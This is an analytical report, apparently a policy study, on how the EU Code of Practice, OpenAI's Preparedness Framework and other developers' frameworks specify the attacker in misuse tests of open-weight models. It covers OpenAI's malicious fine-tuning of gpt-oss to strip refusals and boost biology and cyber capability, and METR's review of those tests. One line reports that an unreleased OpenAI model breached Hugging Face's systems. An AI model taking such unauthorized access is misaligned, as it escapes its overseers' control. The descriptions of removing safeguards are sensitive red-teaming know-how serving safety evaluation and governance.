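The provider also chooses which kind of attacker to describe. "Misuse actors" is plural, so one scenario can include a skilled modifier who removes the model's safeguards and a novice who uses the modified copy. A provider that names only the novice would have to match only the novice's elicitation skill, and the novice may have none. Even then, the provider couldn't just test the released version and report that it refuses, because the glossary's definition of "model" covers the versions that together make up the risk, including advanced versions with few or no safeguards. Appendix 3.4 also gives testers access to the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate.

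Developers often have a "helpful-only" version of a model, trained without the refusals. Access to this version is valuable because it shows what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. But it only partly substitutes for testing by someone who modifies the model, because it doesn't show what the model could do after further training on new data.

### When the misuse-actor clause matters

A provider that chooses a weak attacker must still use state-of-the-art elicitation. The Code's glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology. This goes beyond "best practice", which it defines as whatever the providers of such models accept as best. The standard is stricter than SB 1047's "reasonable care", which could depend partly on what competitors did. Developers have rarely reported malicious fine-tuning tests, but the Code does not allow a provider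 to skip them for that reason.

Appendix 3.2 uses "at least" for both requirements, so the natural reading is that a provider must meet whichever is higher, and a weak attacker in the scenario never lowers the minimum. A provider might argue, on weaker grounds, that the clause on misuse actors defines the minimum because it begins "For this", and that a test is therefore good enough once it matches the attacker in the scenario.

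The clause then adds very little for most attackers, because testers who use the best available methods can already do more than a hobbyist with free software. The research organisation METR (2025) published an example framework based on the Code that reduces the elicitation requirement to one line about using state-of-the-art techniques to avoid underestimating capabilities. That line doesn't mention attackers, but the omission makes almost no difference in a scenario about a hobbyist.

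The floor mainly covers technique, however, and does little to set the amount of resources. A fine-tuning run that uses the best known method is state of the art whether it costs €5,000 or €1 million. Appendix 3.4 requires "adequate" computing, staff and engineering support for testers but gives no figure for any of them, so the choice of assumed attacker affects how much of each a test uses.

| Attacker in the scenario | What the clause adds to the state-of-the-art floor |
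|---|---|
| Novice with a ready-made altered copy | Almost nothing on elicitation, if testers also use an altered model |
| Hobbyist with published tools | Little, except that testers can't skip simple methods that need no training |
| Well-funded team with its own training data | Larger training runs, longer work and better data |
| State laboratory with secret methods | More in principle, but the provider can't copy methods it doesn't know |

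The clause therefore has the most effect when the attacker has a lot of money, time or data. These attackers also cost the most to imitate, so a provider has a financial reason to leave them out. It can do so without writing anything false by choosing a realistic scenario about a hobbyist, for which the clause requires almost nothing beyond what the floor already requires.

The chapter's introductory principles give a small provider some grounds to object that matching a million-euro attacker is disproportionate, since they say that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk and allow simpler compliance for small firms. But proportionality to the risk also supports more scrutiny of a model that nobody can recall. The clause also refers to the attacker's elicitation capabilities, not their spending, so a developer that knows its own model and already owns the processors could probably match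 a million-euro team for less than a million euros.

### Safeguards and the safety margin

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking (getting past refusals through prompts). Providers must take the release strategy into account. This requirement is one of the most useful in the chapter for open-weight models, because users who download a model can remove some of the safeguards the measure lists, namely input and output filters, while the effects of another, filtering the training data, are built into the weights. The measure also lists not publishing the weights at first as a safeguard.

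"Sufficiently" raises the same difficulty as "appropriate". A safeguard might survive an afternoon's work by one person and fail after a month's work by five, so whether it is sufficient depends on the attacker the provider assumes.

Appendix 3.3 requires the depth of safeguard testing to reflect how far the provider's decision to release the model relies on the safeguard. A company that considers its model safe because it refuses dangerous requests must test those refusals thoroughly, including under attack. If it instead relies on the model lacking dangerous knowledge, it can spend less effort on refusals, but its elicitation must be strong enough to find that knowledge if it exists. In either case, an open-weight developer must at some point imitate someone who modifies the model.

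Under Measure 4.1, signatories define measurable risk tiers, based mainly on a model's capabilities, which serve as capability thresholds. They apply a safety margin when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The margin must account for under-elicitation, improvements in capability after the assessment, and people circumventing or disabling safeguards, all of which matter for published weights.

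The margin can make up for a weak attacker only if the provider knows roughly how weak that attacker was. Suppose a provider sets a tier at 60 percent on a test of laboratory planning and allows a margin of 10 points. If its testers reach 45 percent, the model passes. If a better-funded modifier could have reached 65 percent, the margin was too small, but the provider would learn this only by testing or estimating what such a modifier could do. The chapter requires a margin "appropriate for the systemic risk" but gives no size, so the provider chooses both the attacker and the margin meant to cover that attacker's weakness.

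Several of the remedies in Measure 4.2 work better for closed models than for open-weight ones. If a risk is unacceptable or soon will be, the signatory must, as necessary, keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it. Withdrawal and recall achieve little once the weights are public, so a provider of open weights needs a safety margin that covers what attackers may be able to do years later.

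### Who can question the choice

A signatory must prepare a Model Report for the AI Office before placing a model on the market. Measure 7.2 requires the report to give a detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable, including the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. Measure 7.3 also requires it to describe the results of the risk modelling, how the testers elicited the model, what resources they had, and how the risk with safeguards in place compares with the risk from the fully elicited model. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

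An official who reads all this should be able to work out, at least roughly, what attacker the provider assumed. The size of a fine-tuning run and the hours spent on it imply a budget. But Measure 7.3 has no separate entry for the attacker's skill, money or time, so the official may have to infer these from the test, even though the provider could have stated them in a sentence. Measure 10.1 helps because it requires signatories to keep track of their key decisions and give that information to the Office if asked.

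The reporting schedule is a bigger problem for open-weight models than for closed ones. A signatory normally provides the report by the time it places the model on the market. A signatory that the Office considers to be acting in good faith may instead submit an interim version by then and the full report up to 15 business days later. The interim version must contain the justification required by Measure 7.2 but can omit the account of risk modelling and elicitation required by Measure 7.3. The weights could therefore be public for three weeks before the Office reads how the provider tested them, and an objection at that point would mainly affect the next release.

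The public may see even less, because Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and lets them remove commercially sensitive details. A summary needs only a high-level description of the results and safeguards, so it might not specify the attacker at all.

As another check, Appendix 3.5 requires independent external evaluations in addition to the provider's own, unless the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" or the provider searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. Evaluators must be financially independent of the provider and reach their conclusions free of its control. They can contradict the provider about how well the model performs. It is less clear that they can replace the attacker the provider specified, because they test under the same appendix, which refers to scenarios that the provider developed.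 If a scenario was too weak, a good evaluator would at least record that, and the provider must include any available report from the evaluator in its Model Report, subject to confidentiality.

Time also limits what these testers can imitate. The chapter suggests that at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, is appropriate for most risks and methods, but an attacker with downloaded weights can work for as long as they like.

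Open weights make independent testing easier after release. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, and they may do this by publishing the weights. Anyone can then test the model against a stronger attacker than the developer chose, without asking permission. If such work materially undermines the original justification, the signatory should update its report. This can correct the public record and improve the tests of later models.

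The AI Office has the most power to dispute the attacker a provider specifies. It can request the scenario, reject it as inappropriate and run its own evaluation. According to etailment, the Commission is also building its own secure test environments, so it may eventually be able to test models against a different attacker instead of only arguing for one. The Office can't easily do this if the number of covered models grows into the hundreds. The chairs of the drafting groups asked for the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

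The Commission's guidance around the chapter has mostly dealt with subjects that affect who carries out and checks a test more than which attacker the test imitates. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, interprets the commitment on who within a company is responsible for risk. Its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* is a workshop report on the qualifications and independence of outside testers, and the AI Office's *Call for participants* sought expert advice on embedded evaluations.

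In July 2026 the Office also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses with signatories, which cover cases where a provider considers advancing its model's capabilities because competitors have deployed potentially unsafe systems. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the Office said providers should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. This guidance is relevant to an open-weight developer that wants to argue that a rival has already released something similar. But it concerns the baseline for comparison, and a developer could follow it and still assume a weak attacker.

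The drafting chairs also asked the AI Office to provide continuing guidance on how to comply and to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, which would put the first review in 2027. Either the guidance or a review could specify what resources the attacker is assumed to have, without amending the AI Act.

### The thief's budget

The chapter gives figures for the resources of attackers who steal model weights, but not for those of people who misuse them. Measure 6.1 requires signatories to define a Security Goal that names the threat actors their security should withstand. The goal must include "non-state external threats", which the glossary describes as operations by non-state actors roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals spending several months and up to €1 million. These attackers already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks, but no access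 to the target organisation.

| | Weight thief | Misuse actor |
|---|---|---|
| People | About ten | No figure |
| Skill | Experienced cybersecurity professionals | "Capacity" listed as a factor, with no scale |
| Time | Several months | No figure |
| Money | Up to €1 million for the operation | No figure |
| Tools and access | Major attack infrastructure, no access to the target | Left to the scenario |
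| Who sets the minimum | The glossary | The provider, through the scenario |

The definition is structured like one of the five levels in RAND's report on weight theft, which the chapter cites elsewhere as relevant guidance. The drafters could draw on existing work about thieves but had no equally established scale for people who modify models, which may be why they were much more precise here.

The security duty sensibly ends when the developer publishes the weights, and it also exempts models less capable than at least one public model. But this means the Code's only quantified description of an attacker stops applying to an open-weight model on the day of release, when outsiders first gain the access they need to modify it.

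A provider that protects its weights before release already accepts that ten professionals might spend €1 million to steal them. After release, the same group could spend that money on modifying the model, so the provider would need a good explanation for testing only against a hobbyist.

A team that can break into a company may know little about training models, and people might steal weights to sell them or to save development costs, with no interest in biological weapons. The €1 million figure for weight thieves therefore can't simply be applied to the attacker in open-weight model testing. But it does show that the drafters could describe an attacker in numbers in one sentence of a voluntary code, and were willing to make those numbers a minimum.

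### When a modifier becomes a provider

In July 2025, the Commission published guidelines alongside the Code on who is subject to the duties on general-purpose models, as the law firm Skadden (2025) notes. They also cover people who modify someone else's model. As an indicative test, a modifier becomes the provider of a new model when the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

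A third of the computing used to train a model at the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations is about 3.3×10^24 operations. That would cost about $3.3 million at the price implied by SB 1047's main definition, $100 million for 10^26 operations. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, a third would be about 3.3×10^25, close to SB 1047's limit of 3×10^25. The automated software that people use to strip refusals from small models almost certainly needs far less than a third of the original computing, so its users don't become providers.

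This limit resembles SB 1047's but affects testing differently, because no clause in the Code lets a provider ignore an attacker who would exceed it. The glossary defines the "use" of a model as use by the signatory "or other actors", whatever they spend. A group that spends €10 million on retraining a model for an attack might legally become a provider, but it will not file a Model Report, and the original developer still has to consider whether to include such a group in its scenarios.

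The threshold also makes the original provider's test more important. A modifier who stays below it has no duty under these rules to assess the altered model, so the original provider's assessment may be the only one. The chapter encourages signatories to cooperate with "downstream modifiers", which helps with companies that adapt a model for customers but not with people who hide their intentions.

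### Similarly safe or safer models

A provider can avoid some of the chapter's duties by showing that a new model is no more dangerous than an older "safe reference model". The provider then doesn't have to get an independent external evaluation before release, give outside evaluators free access afterwards or publish a summary of the model's report. It still has to identify the risks, run at least light benchmarks and justify the comparison to the AI Office.

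The reference model must either have completed the full assessment or have been on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025. The provider must know enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards, and must have no other reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to pass three tests for the risk in question:

1. The provider doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different risk scenario.
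2. The new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error.
3. The provider knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk.

Under the rule for older models, a model released in early 2025 can serve as a reference even if its developer never tested it against an attacker who modifies it. If a new model matches the reference model's benchmark scores, its provider can treat it as similarly safe even if outside evaluators never examined either model for that threat. Benchmarks also measure only the behavior of the tested version, and two models with equal scores may respond very differently to fine-tuning.

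The comparison is most doubtful when the reference model is closed and the new one has open weights. The two might be the same model, with identical benchmark scores. But publishing the weights gives access to modifiers who had none before, which is a materially different scenario, so the new model should fail the first test. However, the provider writes the scenarios for that test, and a provider that never included a modifier could claim to see no difference. The third test is harder to avoid because the chapter lists release strategy as a source of risk, so the AI Office would have good grounds to treat publication of the weights as a difference the provider knew about.

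## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the gpt-oss tests

OpenAI described the attacker in version 2 of its frontier safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it published on 15 April 2025, three months before the EU Code appeared. In August 2025 it reported how it had tested an open-weight model against such an attacker. The framework deals with "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High generally needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

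### The novice and the adversary

A model reaches the High threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives "novice" actors enough help to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI measures this help against a baseline of unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, and defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". The novice is the uplifted actor, and is better prepared than the "ordinary person" in SB 1047's exception. The definition still covers both a second-year biology student and a junior laboratory technician, who would probably get stuck at different steps. OpenAI doesn't specify how much money or time the novice has, or whether the novice works alone.

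The 2021 baseline is fixed, so OpenAI can't conclude that a model falls below High merely because rivals have since released models that give the same help.

The Critical threshold for biology covers an expert who develops a new and highly dangerous threat, or a model that can do all the work without a person. In cybersecurity, the High threshold describes what the model does, such as automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, but not who is using it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet California's SB 53 and the EU Code, repeats the definition of the novice. Its equivalent cyber tier partly identifies the user by referring to substantial help for "small organizations".

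Under the Preparedness Framework, evaluations should approximate everything that "the adversary contemplated by our threat model" could get out of the model. Testers use the highest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds, which are programs that let a model use tools and work through a task in steps. OpenAI intends these measures to approximate "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors". Testers should also adapt them to the access attackers will have, for example by fine-tuning the model if OpenAI plans to release the weights.

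The framework contains little else about the modifier beyond that example. Under this wording, OpenAI couldn't release weights after testing only prompts, and "high end" excludes a test that imitates nobody stronger than a hobbyist. The upper limit depends on a threat model that OpenAI writes and its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, approves. The framework doesn't specify the adversary's budget, team size or working time. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticized a similar gap in the company's security commitments and called for OpenAI to discuss which actors it plans to withstand and which it doesn't.

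The choice of adversary matters especially for open weights because a High capability result would probably stop the release. The framework lists three kinds of argument that a High model is safe from malicious users: the model robustly refuses, OpenAI monitors use and stops abusers in time, or only trustworthy people get access. Only the first can apply to published weights, and the refusals would have to survive retraining. An open-weight model therefore has to test below High, and the measured capability depends on how hard the testers tried.

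OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the release, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, which would be difficult if both were publishing weights.

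### The rewrite announced in August 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework. An unreleased OpenAI model had breached Hugging Face's systems, and a forthcoming model called Astra looked like it might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that much of the framework dates to 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a plan to combine monitoring, alignment and security safeguards across training and deployment. These changes mostly concern what a model might do inside OpenAI's own systems, and the announcement doesn't mention outsiders altering downloaded weights.

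OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a version 3 of the framework after the rewrite. Its *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, placed Astra at the Critical level under the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 update. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, covers sandboxes, monitoring and blocking safeguards, which mainly help with models that OpenAI runs itself. As far as public documents show, the April 2025 example about fine-tuning is still OpenAI's rule for open weights.

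### What the "determined attackers" had

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reported OpenAI's tests of a near-final version of the larger model in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They noted that developers of earlier open-weight models had reported how often the released model refused unsafe requests, which did not account for "determined attackers" who could retrain it to stop refusing or to become better at causing harm.

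The paper doesn't define "determined". Its threat model section instead describes "a realistic adversary" with certain resources, and other passages show what the testers used when they played that adversary. The description is fairly detailed on machine learning but gives little detail on the rest of the eight items that a complete specification needs.

| Item | What the paper grants or withholds | What the testers used |
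|---|---|---|
| Aim | Removing refusals, and raising capability in a dangerous field | Both, in biology and cybersecurity |
| Machine-learning skill | Technical expertise and knowledge of machine learning, but not enough to build a comparable model from scratch | OpenAI's researchers and its most effective internal training methods |
| Domain knowledge | No separate level | Expert data that a novice probably couldn't assemble |
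| Money and compute | A high budget, "e.g., 7 figures USD in GPU hours", but not enough to build a comparable model from scratch | No published cost |
| Time | No limit or length | No published figure |
| Data | The ability to collect data on the harmful subject | Public, internal and machine-generated datasets |
| Organisation | No team size or structure | A company research team |
| Access to other tools | Strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning | A web browser, a terminal with security software, and stronger OpenAI models to help produce training data |

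The testers mainly used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the answers or actions the trainer wants. OpenAI had already built the systems to do this for its own products. An outside team with $5 million could rent the same number of processors and still need months to build comparable software, so the testers probably had better training software than most attackers with that budget. The testers also used OpenAI's o3, a closed model, to produce some of the training examples.

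"Seven figures" covers anything from $1 million to just under $10 million, all of it below SB 1047's $10 million limit. Because the "e.g." marks the figure as only an example, a reader can't tell whether the test would have included $9 million of computing. The figure also covers only processor time, and the paper doesn't estimate the cost of the specialists who write training data.

The only resources explicitly denied to the paper's adversary are the expertise and computing needed to train a model of gpt-oss's level from scratch. This limit is defensible because anyone who can build an equally capable model gains relatively little by downloading one. But it conflicts with the paper's other stated purpose of estimating what "the most sophisticated actors" could do, since rival developers and some governments are more sophisticated than this adversary. The test is closer to a realistic bad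 case than to the worst case in the paper's title.

The testers also did less than their adversary could have afforded. They did no additional pre-training, the early stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of text, so they didn't put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that doing so might have produced further gains. They also describe their datasets as small and incomplete and their scaffolds as basic. A team with several million dollars could have improved on all of these without training a new model from scratch.

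Some evidence suggests that additional pre-training wouldn't have helped attackers quickly. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology-related datasets in gpt-oss's training data, but the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model trained without that reduction. Wallace and colleagues infer that attackers might not get easy gains by adding biology data back. The comparison is weaker evidence about the documents that OpenAI removed altogether, because it concerns a reduction in general biology data.

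### Removing refusals and raising capability

One of the testers' two aims was to make the model comply with requests it had learned to refuse. Further training reduced its refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero, and the model could keep its general abilities. This result matters for any developer that counts refusals as a safeguard for open weights, although achieving it required skill and infrastructure that many attackers lack. Counts of altered models on Hugging Face suggest that people with far fewer resources can also remove refusals, at least from smaller models.

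The other aim was to make the model as capable as possible in a dangerous field. For biology, the testers trained it to search the web while reasoning and gave it specialist material, including examples aimed at its weakest skill, finding errors in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. They left out self-improvement because they considered gpt-oss far from High capability in that area and didn't expect modest extra training to change that.

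Pursuing both aims distinguishes refusal from inability. On long written questions about biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model scored above the approximate expert level of 20 percent. Testing only the released model would have shown almost no danger on that benchmark.

The method also connects the person who modifies the model with the novice in the High threshold. Wallace and colleagues say that assembling some of their data takes more expertise than a novice has, and that this helps them estimate an upper bound on the risk from novices. They are right to separate the two people. But no novices took part in the reported tests. The researchers scored the altered model on question sets and left it to judgement what a novice could do with a model that had those scores.

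### Scores against o3 and other open models

OpenAI compared the altered model mainly with o3, which it had already judged below High in both fields. The open-weight comparisons were DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. All of these date from mid-2025. OpenAI has since classed Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, so the scores are useful mainly as a record of how the company reached its decision.

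In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 on one of four internal benchmarks, by a single point, and trailed it on the others.

| Biology benchmark | Expert level | Altered gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Hard-to-find practical knowledge | 80% | Below | One point above | Similar to Kimi K2 |
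| Errors in published procedures (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Errors in unpublished procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

The 80 percent expert level is the score of the experts' most common answers, whereas the 36.4 percent level is the 80th percentile of individual experts' scores. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results for the final release version of the model, so its figures differ slightly from the paper's. In the model card, o3 leads on practical knowledge as well.

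SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four further tests. On average, the altered model scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web access. In the model card, OpenAI adds that SecureBio's wider assessment found that the model was less reliable than o3 and lacked its depth.

Performing below o3 did not necessarily put gpt-oss far below OpenAI's High threshold. METR, which reviewed the tests, describes o3 as close to that threshold and reports that it had passed the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations, the exception being ProtocolQA, which tests troubleshooting of laboratory protocols. OpenAI had also treated ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, as High in biology. The case that gpt-oss was below High therefore relied heavily on its weakness at troubleshooting laboratory work. An attacker with a larger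 budget than the tests assumed might have spent the extra money on improving that skill.

The cybersecurity results were further from OpenAI's threshold. The altered model scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level challenges, according to the model card. On five simulated networks, which required more steps, no model succeeded without help. Specialist training barely changed the results. The original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and web access rarely helped. Wallace and colleagues attribute most failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too early. They also tried other training and prompting methods, but none added more than four points.

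A test result can depend on the attacker's circumstances, and OpenAI's description of the adversary could fit attackers in very different ones. The researchers estimated in the paper that gpt-oss would need about 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional set. A well-funded group using its own computers to search public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts. Someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't, because hundreds of failures would attract attention.

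### The conclusions on High and on marginal risk

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the High capability level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after fine-tuning with what OpenAI calls its "field-leading training stack". The paper does not give a final classification and treats the scores as one part of a judgement that also includes threat models and safeguards.

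OpenAI also asked whether releasing gpt-oss would add much to what open-weight models could already do in biology. It concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of capability but wouldn't substantially advance the frontier, since another open model already scored at or near its level on most evaluations. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, but Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during testing. Those two models raised the baseline, which made the added risk of releasing the same model look smaller.

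This comparison also only partly simulates a determined attacker. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm but not the rival models. On the long biology questions, it used prompts to get past the rival models' refusals and gave them no web access. Wallace and colleagues admit that they therefore underestimate what an attacker could do with the other models. They expect most differences in the set-up to favour gpt-oss, so their finding of small added risk would be more likely to overstate the risk than understate it.

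That argument is reasonable, but a direct comparison would establish more. The researchers list ease of fine-tuning among the factors they didn't measure. On TroubleshootingBench, gpt-oss scored higher than the other open models even before the extra training. A full estimate of marginal risk would require giving the same attacker access to every model compared, which OpenAI says it lacked the capacity to do.

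The paper also warns against relying on marginal risk alone, because a series of open-weight releases could each add a little and together reach High or Critical. OpenAI's threshold guards against this because its 2021 baseline is fixed, but a developer that compared its model only with the latest rival would lack this protection.

### METR's review

METR reviewed the method alongside SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. OpenAI asked for recommendations about eliciting dangerous capabilities or adding evaluations. The recommendations had to be relevant to catastrophic risk and feasible within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI reviewed its published account. METR reports that this review did not change its conclusions.

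The reviewers saw an early draft of the paper, details of the training data, and results from applying the method to o4-mini. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. In one of the six, METR asked OpenAI to clarify how much computing, machine-learning expertise and data it assumed "low-resource actors" would have. Others would have made the simulated attacker stronger or easier to judge. METR wanted training data closer to ProtocolQA, graphs showing how results changed with more computing per question, and refusal rates before and after fine-tuning.

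OpenAI acted on all of these. It added machine-generated laboratory procedures with deliberate errors to the training data, published graphs, and reported results for a version with only its refusals removed. METR accepted the paper's threat-model section as an answer to the question about low-resource actors. But the adversary in that section has a seven-figure computing budget, so the answer fits only if "low" means low compared with a leading AI company. OpenAI says it clarified these assumptions and left cost estimates for later.

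The missing estimates matter less for the High threshold, since a weaker attacker is unlikely to succeed where a much stronger one failed. They matter more for the paper's other stated question, how easily someone could alter the model this way after release. The published results don't show whether an attacker would have to spend $3 million, which few groups will do, or could get most of the gain for $30,000, which many could afford.

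OpenAI implemented five of METR's six urgent recommendations, in METR's judgment, and partly addressed the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it registered them. Outsiders can therefore see the scores and the expert baselines, but they don't know which result would have stopped the release.

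METR writes that OpenAI's model card reports that OpenAI adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's own table adds up to 8. The model card counts 22 recommendations from all reviewers, of which OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent.

In the model card, OpenAI gives reasons for declining the other three urgent recommendations, without naming the reviewer behind each:

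- It did not apply a method that picks the best of several attempts to every evaluation, because it had partly tested this elsewhere and expected little gain.
- It did not drop ProtocolQA from its criteria, because the benchmark gave a safety signal that the others lacked.
- It did not calculate how far open models could fill in for closed models that refuse, because closed models already answered nearly all of the harmless stand-in tasks.

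Only the proposal about repeated attempts would have strengthened the simulated attacker. OpenAI's reason for declining it fits the published results reasonably well. In biology, taking the model's most common answer over several attempts at the same multiple-choice question didn't improve its score. Letting the model choose among several possible next steps produced only small gains in cybersecurity. Neither experiment covers every benchmark, though.

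METR also reports that OpenAI did not ask it to consider actors with more resources than the assumed adversary, even if they raised the model's dangerous abilities by accident. The paper doesn't state this limit explicitly. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively and publishes the result for others to develop further. The start-up may have no harmful aim, and the people who misuse its model may have very little money, so neither need resemble OpenAI's adversary. The test covers this division between modifier and uplifted actor only when the modifier's resources stay within OpenAI's description.

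### Was "determined" defined before the test?

OpenAI had partly defined the attacker four months before it released gpt-oss. Its Preparedness Framework called for fine-tuning when OpenAI plans to publish weights, and for elicitation near the high end of what the company expects from threat actors. The Safety Advisory Group also had to approve a threat model for each tracked category, so OpenAI may have had a fuller, unpublished description of the attacker.

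The public record doesn't show that OpenAI set the attacker's resources before it began testing. OpenAI had already tried the method on o4-mini when METR asked it to clarify how much computing, expertise and data it assumed the attacker had. It then ran the experiments on gpt-oss and published its description of the attacker together with the results. The seven-figure budget may have guided those experiments, or the team may have written it afterwards to describe roughly what it had done, and the paper's wording fits both explanations.

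If the determined attacker is defined after a test as someone with the data, tools and persistence the testers used, the testers can't fall short. If OpenAI had published beforehand that the attacker had, for example, $5 million, six people and four months, reviewers could have checked whether the team spent that much effort or explained why less was enough. Because it didn't, reviewers can check the method and the direction of the results but not whether the testers stopped too soon.

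"Determined" describes the attacker's motive, and readers have to infer the rest from the paper's threat-model section and experiments. The paper gives no figures for the attacker's time or organisation, two of the things that most distinguish a determined attacker from a casual one. It is still more informative than the framework, because it gives a rough budget, openly excludes one class of actor and describes several ways its testers may have fallen short of the most an attacker could achieve.

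### Later open weights

OpenAI has released more open-weight models since August 2025. TechInformed reports that the company released gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes, 120b and 20b. These models check text against safety rules that a developer supplies, and anyone can download them from Hugging Face. OpenAI made them by fine-tuning gpt-oss.

There is no clear public evidence that OpenAI repeated the test with the same attacker on gpt-oss-safeguard. The framework didn't ordinarily require it to. Under a footnote, a model fine-tuned by OpenAI from one below the High capability threshold needs no additional safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. Relying on the earlier result seems sensible for a tool that classifies text, but the exemption would be harder to defend for a version with extensive new training in biology or hacking.

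The earlier result also becomes outdated, even for the original weights. Under the framework, any single round of elicitation gives a lower bound on what a model can do, and OpenAI commits to watching for better techniques and reassessing its evaluations as needed. The testers used o3 to write some of their training examples in 2025, but attackers who download gpt-oss today can use newer models to do this.

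## How the other published frameworks describe threat actors

Most developers describe the attacker in less detail than OpenAI did for gpt-oss, and some don't describe one at all. Zhang copied out every description of a threat actor for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the frontier safety frameworks of twelve developers, as they stood on 21 April 2026. Besides OpenAI, Meta and NVIDIA, the survey covers Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, the American coding start-up Magic and the South Korean internet company NAVER.

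The group of developers has been stable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) already counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025. The text of the frameworks changes faster. Two months before the survey's cut-off date, Microsoft replaced the version that Zhang quotes, but kept the same descriptions of actors. Anthropic rewrote one of its descriptions five weeks after that date.

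The table below leaves out OpenAI, Meta and NVIDIA and orders the other nine roughly by how specifically they describe the attacker. It gives the later text for Anthropic and Microsoft, and Zhang's quotations for the rest, with the date of the version quoted.

| Developer and version | Description of the attacker | What the wording fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere (February 2025), NAVER (August 2024), xAI (December 2025) | None | Nothing |
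| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | "low to medium resourced actors"; "well-resourced state actors" | A rough level of resources, without figures |
| G42 (February 2025) | "individual with only introductory biology experience"; "Even a determined actor" | Knowledge of biology for one, motive for the other |
| Amazon (February 2025) | "a non-subject matter expert"; a hacker with "undergraduate level understanding" | Domain knowledge |
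| Microsoft (February 2026) | Low-skilled; medium-skilled, such as "STEM education"; expert, with "PhD level education in related fields" | Education, for two of three levels |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate STEM degrees; a "well-resourced team" | Education, and a rough budget for the team |
| Magic (July 2024) | A "talented Computer Science undergrad level" attacker with three months and $1 million of compute | Skill, time and money |

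Nearly all of these wordings describe the actor who receives uplift from the model. None mentions released weights or describes someone who alters a model for other people to use.

Zhang uses "none" both for frameworks that don't discuss a field and for those that discuss the danger without describing an attacker. In either case, the developer can test against any attacker it likes, and no reader can show that it chose the wrong one.

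### What a degree measures

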